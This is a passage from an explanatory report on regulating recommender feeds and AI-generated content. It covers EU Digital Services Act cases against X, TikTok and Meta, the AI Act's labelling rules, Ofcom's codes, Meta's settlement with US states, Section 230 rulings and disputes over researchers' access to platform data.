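The DSA largely leaves the method to the platform and does not require a randomized trial or define a neutral ranking for comparison. An independent auditor, paid by the platform, checks compliance every year, and the Commission can demand data and explanations of algorithms. But Solarova and colleagues argue that documents and managers' assurances can't show what a constantly changing recommender does, and that auditors need to test its behaviour over time.

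A platform can also leave a generator out of its assessment. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that X did not assess Grok in any of its three annual risk reports, although it had built the chatbot into its network. X therefore did not assess its generator and ranking together, though other platforms may. Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. In one of the reports, X also called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item".

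### The Commission's open cases

In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok. It also extended an older investigation of X's recommender to cover its switch to a Grok-based ranking system. Neither investigation appears to have reached a final decision. The Commission approved a compliance plan from X in July, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026), but on 3 December Vergnolle still described the Grok investigation as undecided.

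The case against TikTok is the closest to the concern about borderline content. In a notice of 6 November 2026, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the European Commission describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with. The Commission considers this harmful when the videos are about, for example, sadness, isolation or body image. It preliminarily found that TikTok did not adequately assess or reduce the risk. TikTok disputes this and could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026).

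Each video in such a rabbit hole could comply with TikTok's rules, so the Commission is treating the ranking itself as a possible breach. The notice shows how the Commission reads the law, but it gives no figures for how often users fall into rabbit holes.

AiSeek's *EU Commission preliminarily finds TikTok in breach of DSA over feed risks* (2026) lists two earlier findings against TikTok. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) gives the dates of two findings against Meta.

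| Company | Subject | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| X | Grok | Under investigation |
| X | Recommender | Under investigation |
| TikTok | Addictive design | Preliminary finding in February |
| TikTok | Protection of minors | Preliminary finding in July |
| TikTok | Rabbit holes | Preliminary finding in November |
| Meta | Children under 13 on its apps | Preliminary finding in April |
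| Meta | Addictive design | Preliminary finding in July |

A preliminary finding sets out the Commission's case, and the company can respond before the Commission decides. In its July finding against Meta, the Commission named personalised recommendations alongside infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications.

### A gap in the rules on advertising

Outside tests can also show that a platform obeys a rule but does not prevent the harm the rule was meant to address. The DSA bans platforms from showing minors advertisements based on profiling, which means using personal data to infer traits such as a user's interests. But a post counts as an advertisement only if someone pays the platform to promote it. The ban does not apply if a brand pays an influencer instead, or posts a promotional video on its own account.

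Solarova and colleagues ran three pairs of TikTok accounts for ten days and collected 7,095 videos, of which 1,346 contained some form of advertising. Minors' accounts received few paid advertisements, and these showed no sign of profiling. Other promotional videos matched the minors' interests five to eight times more strongly than paid advertisements matched the adults' interests. The match was strongest for promotions that their creators had not disclosed.

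The result shows that checking only TikTok's advertising system would have missed most of the problem. It doesn't show that TikTok gave promotions special treatment, because a recommender also matches ordinary videos to a user's interests. The sample was also small, with only three pairs, and an AI model sorted the videos.

Companies could use the same gap for AI-generated promotions. Suppose a company generates a video to appeal to 15-year-olds who worry about their skin. The ban applies if the company pays TikTok to target those users, but not if it posts the video on its own account, where the recommender can show it to the same teenagers for free. Solarova and colleagues want the EU to widen the definition of an advertisement and extend the ban on profiling to match.

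### Model makers and platforms under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires companies that supply generators to mark the output in a form that software can detect. Under the Act, anyone who uses a generator professionally to make a deepfake, meaning realistic content that could pass for authentic, must disclose that it is artificial. Companies that supply the most powerful general-purpose models must test them and reduce systemic risks.

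A platform that only hosts other people's videos has neither of the AI Act's labelling duties for them. Its duties come mainly from the DSA. A company that runs both a generator and a very large feed has duties under both laws, but the AI Act does not require it to test how the feed ranks the generator's output.

The AI Act, as passed in 2024, scheduled the labelling rules to start on 2 August 2026. The EU later gave suppliers of existing generators a few extra months to add the machine-readable marks. A separate ban on AI tools that undress people in images took effect in the first week of December 2026. Vergnolle questions whether new bans are a better response to the Grok episode than enforcing the DSA.

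The marks could make the supply and exposure shares of generated content much easier to measure if they survive editing and re-uploading. They do not identify borderline content. The strawberry cartoon's file should carry a mark, but its creator does not have to disclose anything to viewers, because nobody would mistake the cartoon for a real event.

### Ranking under the UK's Online Safety Act

The UK's Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess the risks of illegal content and of content harmful to children, including risks from their algorithms. Ofcom's codes of practice recommend ways to comply, but platforms can use other measures that protect users as required.

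The codes recommend that riskier services keep material such as pornography and content promoting suicide or eating disorders out of children's recommended feeds, and that they give some other harmful material, such as violent content, less prominence in those feeds. These measures apply to AI-generated posts as well as those made by people.

Ofcom also recommends that certain services collect safety data when they test changes to a recommender, so that they can check whether a change is likely to expose users to more illegal content. These tests resemble the randomized trials described earlier, except that they don't cover content that is borderline but legal.

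### Meta's agreement with American states

In August 2026 Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, which had accused it of encouraging excessive use by children and teenagers. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. Most of the terms last ten years, and courts can enforce them, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Private individuals cannot sue over violations.

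PPC Land reports that under the terms, Meta must let users under 18 in those places choose a chronological feed of accounts they follow as their default, and remind them of the option every 90 days. They can also turn off autoplay. By default, they will not see like counts on posts, including their own, which removes one signal that teenage creators could use to decide what to make next.

The agreement also limits teenagers to two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined unless a parent approves more. Suppose a teenager now spends four hours a day on the apps and sees ten borderline videos. If the mix of videos stays the same, the limit would cut that to five without any change to the ranking. The agreement does not remove infinite scroll (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*).

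The chronological option would keep out AI videos from accounts a teenager doesn't follow. It would not be a fair test of the ranking, though, because teenagers who choose it will probably differ from those who don't.

The agreement's most relevant provision for borderline content covers "Sensitive Aggregate Content", such as posts about people's weight, muscular bodies or emotional distress. Meta must maintain measures that interrupt repeated exposure to these posts, even though each one may be acceptable on its own.

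The agreement requires some measurement, but apparently not of amplification. An independent auditor can have access to raw data, internal documents and staff where relevant, and Meta must provide figures on how well its prompts to take a break work. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) also says the company will regularly evaluate how often teenagers have potentially harmful experiences. Neither Meta nor PPC Land mentions a requirement to compare two rankings or to count AI-generated posts separately. Meta describes the terms as applying to Instagram and Facebook, so the Vibes feed in its AI app may fall outside them.

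If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to fix it, which the auditor must approve. The public will get only summaries without confidential material, and PPC Land expected the first summary to be more than a year away. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the public was unlikely to see the actual data.

Other governments may find it hard to impose similar terms on companies that don't agree to them. *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) reports concerns that some of the terms would be found unconstitutional if a law or court order required them.

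### Does immunity cover recommending and generating?

Lawsuits can also reveal a platform's internal tests, because the company may have to hand over evidence if a case survives early attempts to dismiss it. Platforms often try to end cases early under Section 230, a 1996 law that generally protects them from liability for publishing what other people provide. American courts disagree about whether it also protects recommendations.

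In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled in *Anderson v. TikTok* that recommendations are the platform's own speech and therefore fall outside Section 230. Techdirt's *The Third Circuit’s Section 230 Decision In Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) dismisses the reasoning as "pure poppycock". In August 2026 a federal court in San Jose took a different view, holding that the constitutional right to free speech protects blocking content but not recommending it, according to Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026).

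Both rulings went against the platforms, but their reasoning conflicts. If a recommendation is the platform's own speech, the platform may lose immunity but gain constitutional protection from regulation. If it isn't, states can regulate it more easily, but the platform has a better argument that it merely passes on what others have posted.

Other courts have avoided the question or focused on product design. Massachusetts' highest court ruled in April 2026 that Section 230 did not block the state's design claims against Meta. *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August a federal appeals court let about 2,400 addiction lawsuits continue. That court held only that Meta could not yet appeal, and did not decide whether Section 230 applied. Cope (2026) objects in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that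 this will make platforms of all sizes fight long and costly cases before a court dismisses them.

Claims against platforms can also fail on causation. *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting* (Peltz, 2026) reports that New York's highest court voted 4–3 in November 2026 to dismiss claims by survivors and victims' relatives, who had argued that social media helped to radicalise the racist killer. For Meta, YouTube and Reddit, the majority relied on causation instead of Section 230, holding that the killer's actions were not a foreseeable result of how the companies had designed their platforms.

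Goldman (2026) notes in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting* that the majority limited this conclusion to the case's unusual facts. A teenager who claimed that a feed had harmed them directly could still win. One judge in the majority warned that liability would be very broad if a correlation between social media use and a harmful act were enough to establish it. A plaintiff might therefore need much better evidence of cause and effect than view counts.

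Section 230 may not protect a platform that generates content itself, because it covers only liability for information that someone else provides. The law treats anyone who helps to create or develop a post as a provider of it. If a creator makes the strawberry cartoon with another company's tool and uploads it to Instagram, Meta can argue that it only hosted the video. That argument is weaker for a Vibes clip that Meta's own generator made from a user's prompt. It would be weaker still for a video that a platform made without a prompt, as Kuaishou does with ads.

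No American appeals court appears to have settled whether AI-generated material qualifies for protection. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that it might not, but his remark isn't binding.

### The dispute over data

Outsiders can record what a feed shows, but to measure amplification across a platform they usually need its data or its cooperation.

The DSA lets independent researchers request non-public data to study systemic risk. They apply to a national regulator and must show that they can keep the data secure. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would seriously endanger security or trade secrets, but it has to suggest an alternative. The detailed rules took effect in October 2025. Researchers can ask for the results of a platform's own A/B tests, but they can't order the platform to run a new one.

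Access has been slow even for public data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to this data. In October 2025 it had preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta made access too burdensome.

Platforms have a serious privacy argument for withholding data from researchers. A viewing history can reveal a person's illness or sexuality, and removing the name may not hide whose it is. The risk is real, since Meta's August agreement includes about $459 million to resolve complaints over Facebook users' information that reached third parties. But privacy is a much stronger reason to refuse researchers raw histories than to refuse them totals.

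Platforms also want to keep the details of their ranking from competitors, and from creators who might exploit them. If creators knew that replies counted for far more than likes, more of them might write posts designed to start arguments. Secrecy only partly prevents this, because creators can still learn what works from their own view counts. It also prevents outsiders from checking the ranking, since even X's published code leaves out the weights.

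A platform could publish the results of a test without revealing its model weights or any user's history. For example, it could report what share of views went to cruel videos under engagement ranking and under a neutral ranking. An auditor with access to the raw data would need to check the sampling and the ratings. The auditor should also approve the neutral ranking in advance, because a platform that chose it after seeing the results could pick the one that made its amplification look smallest.
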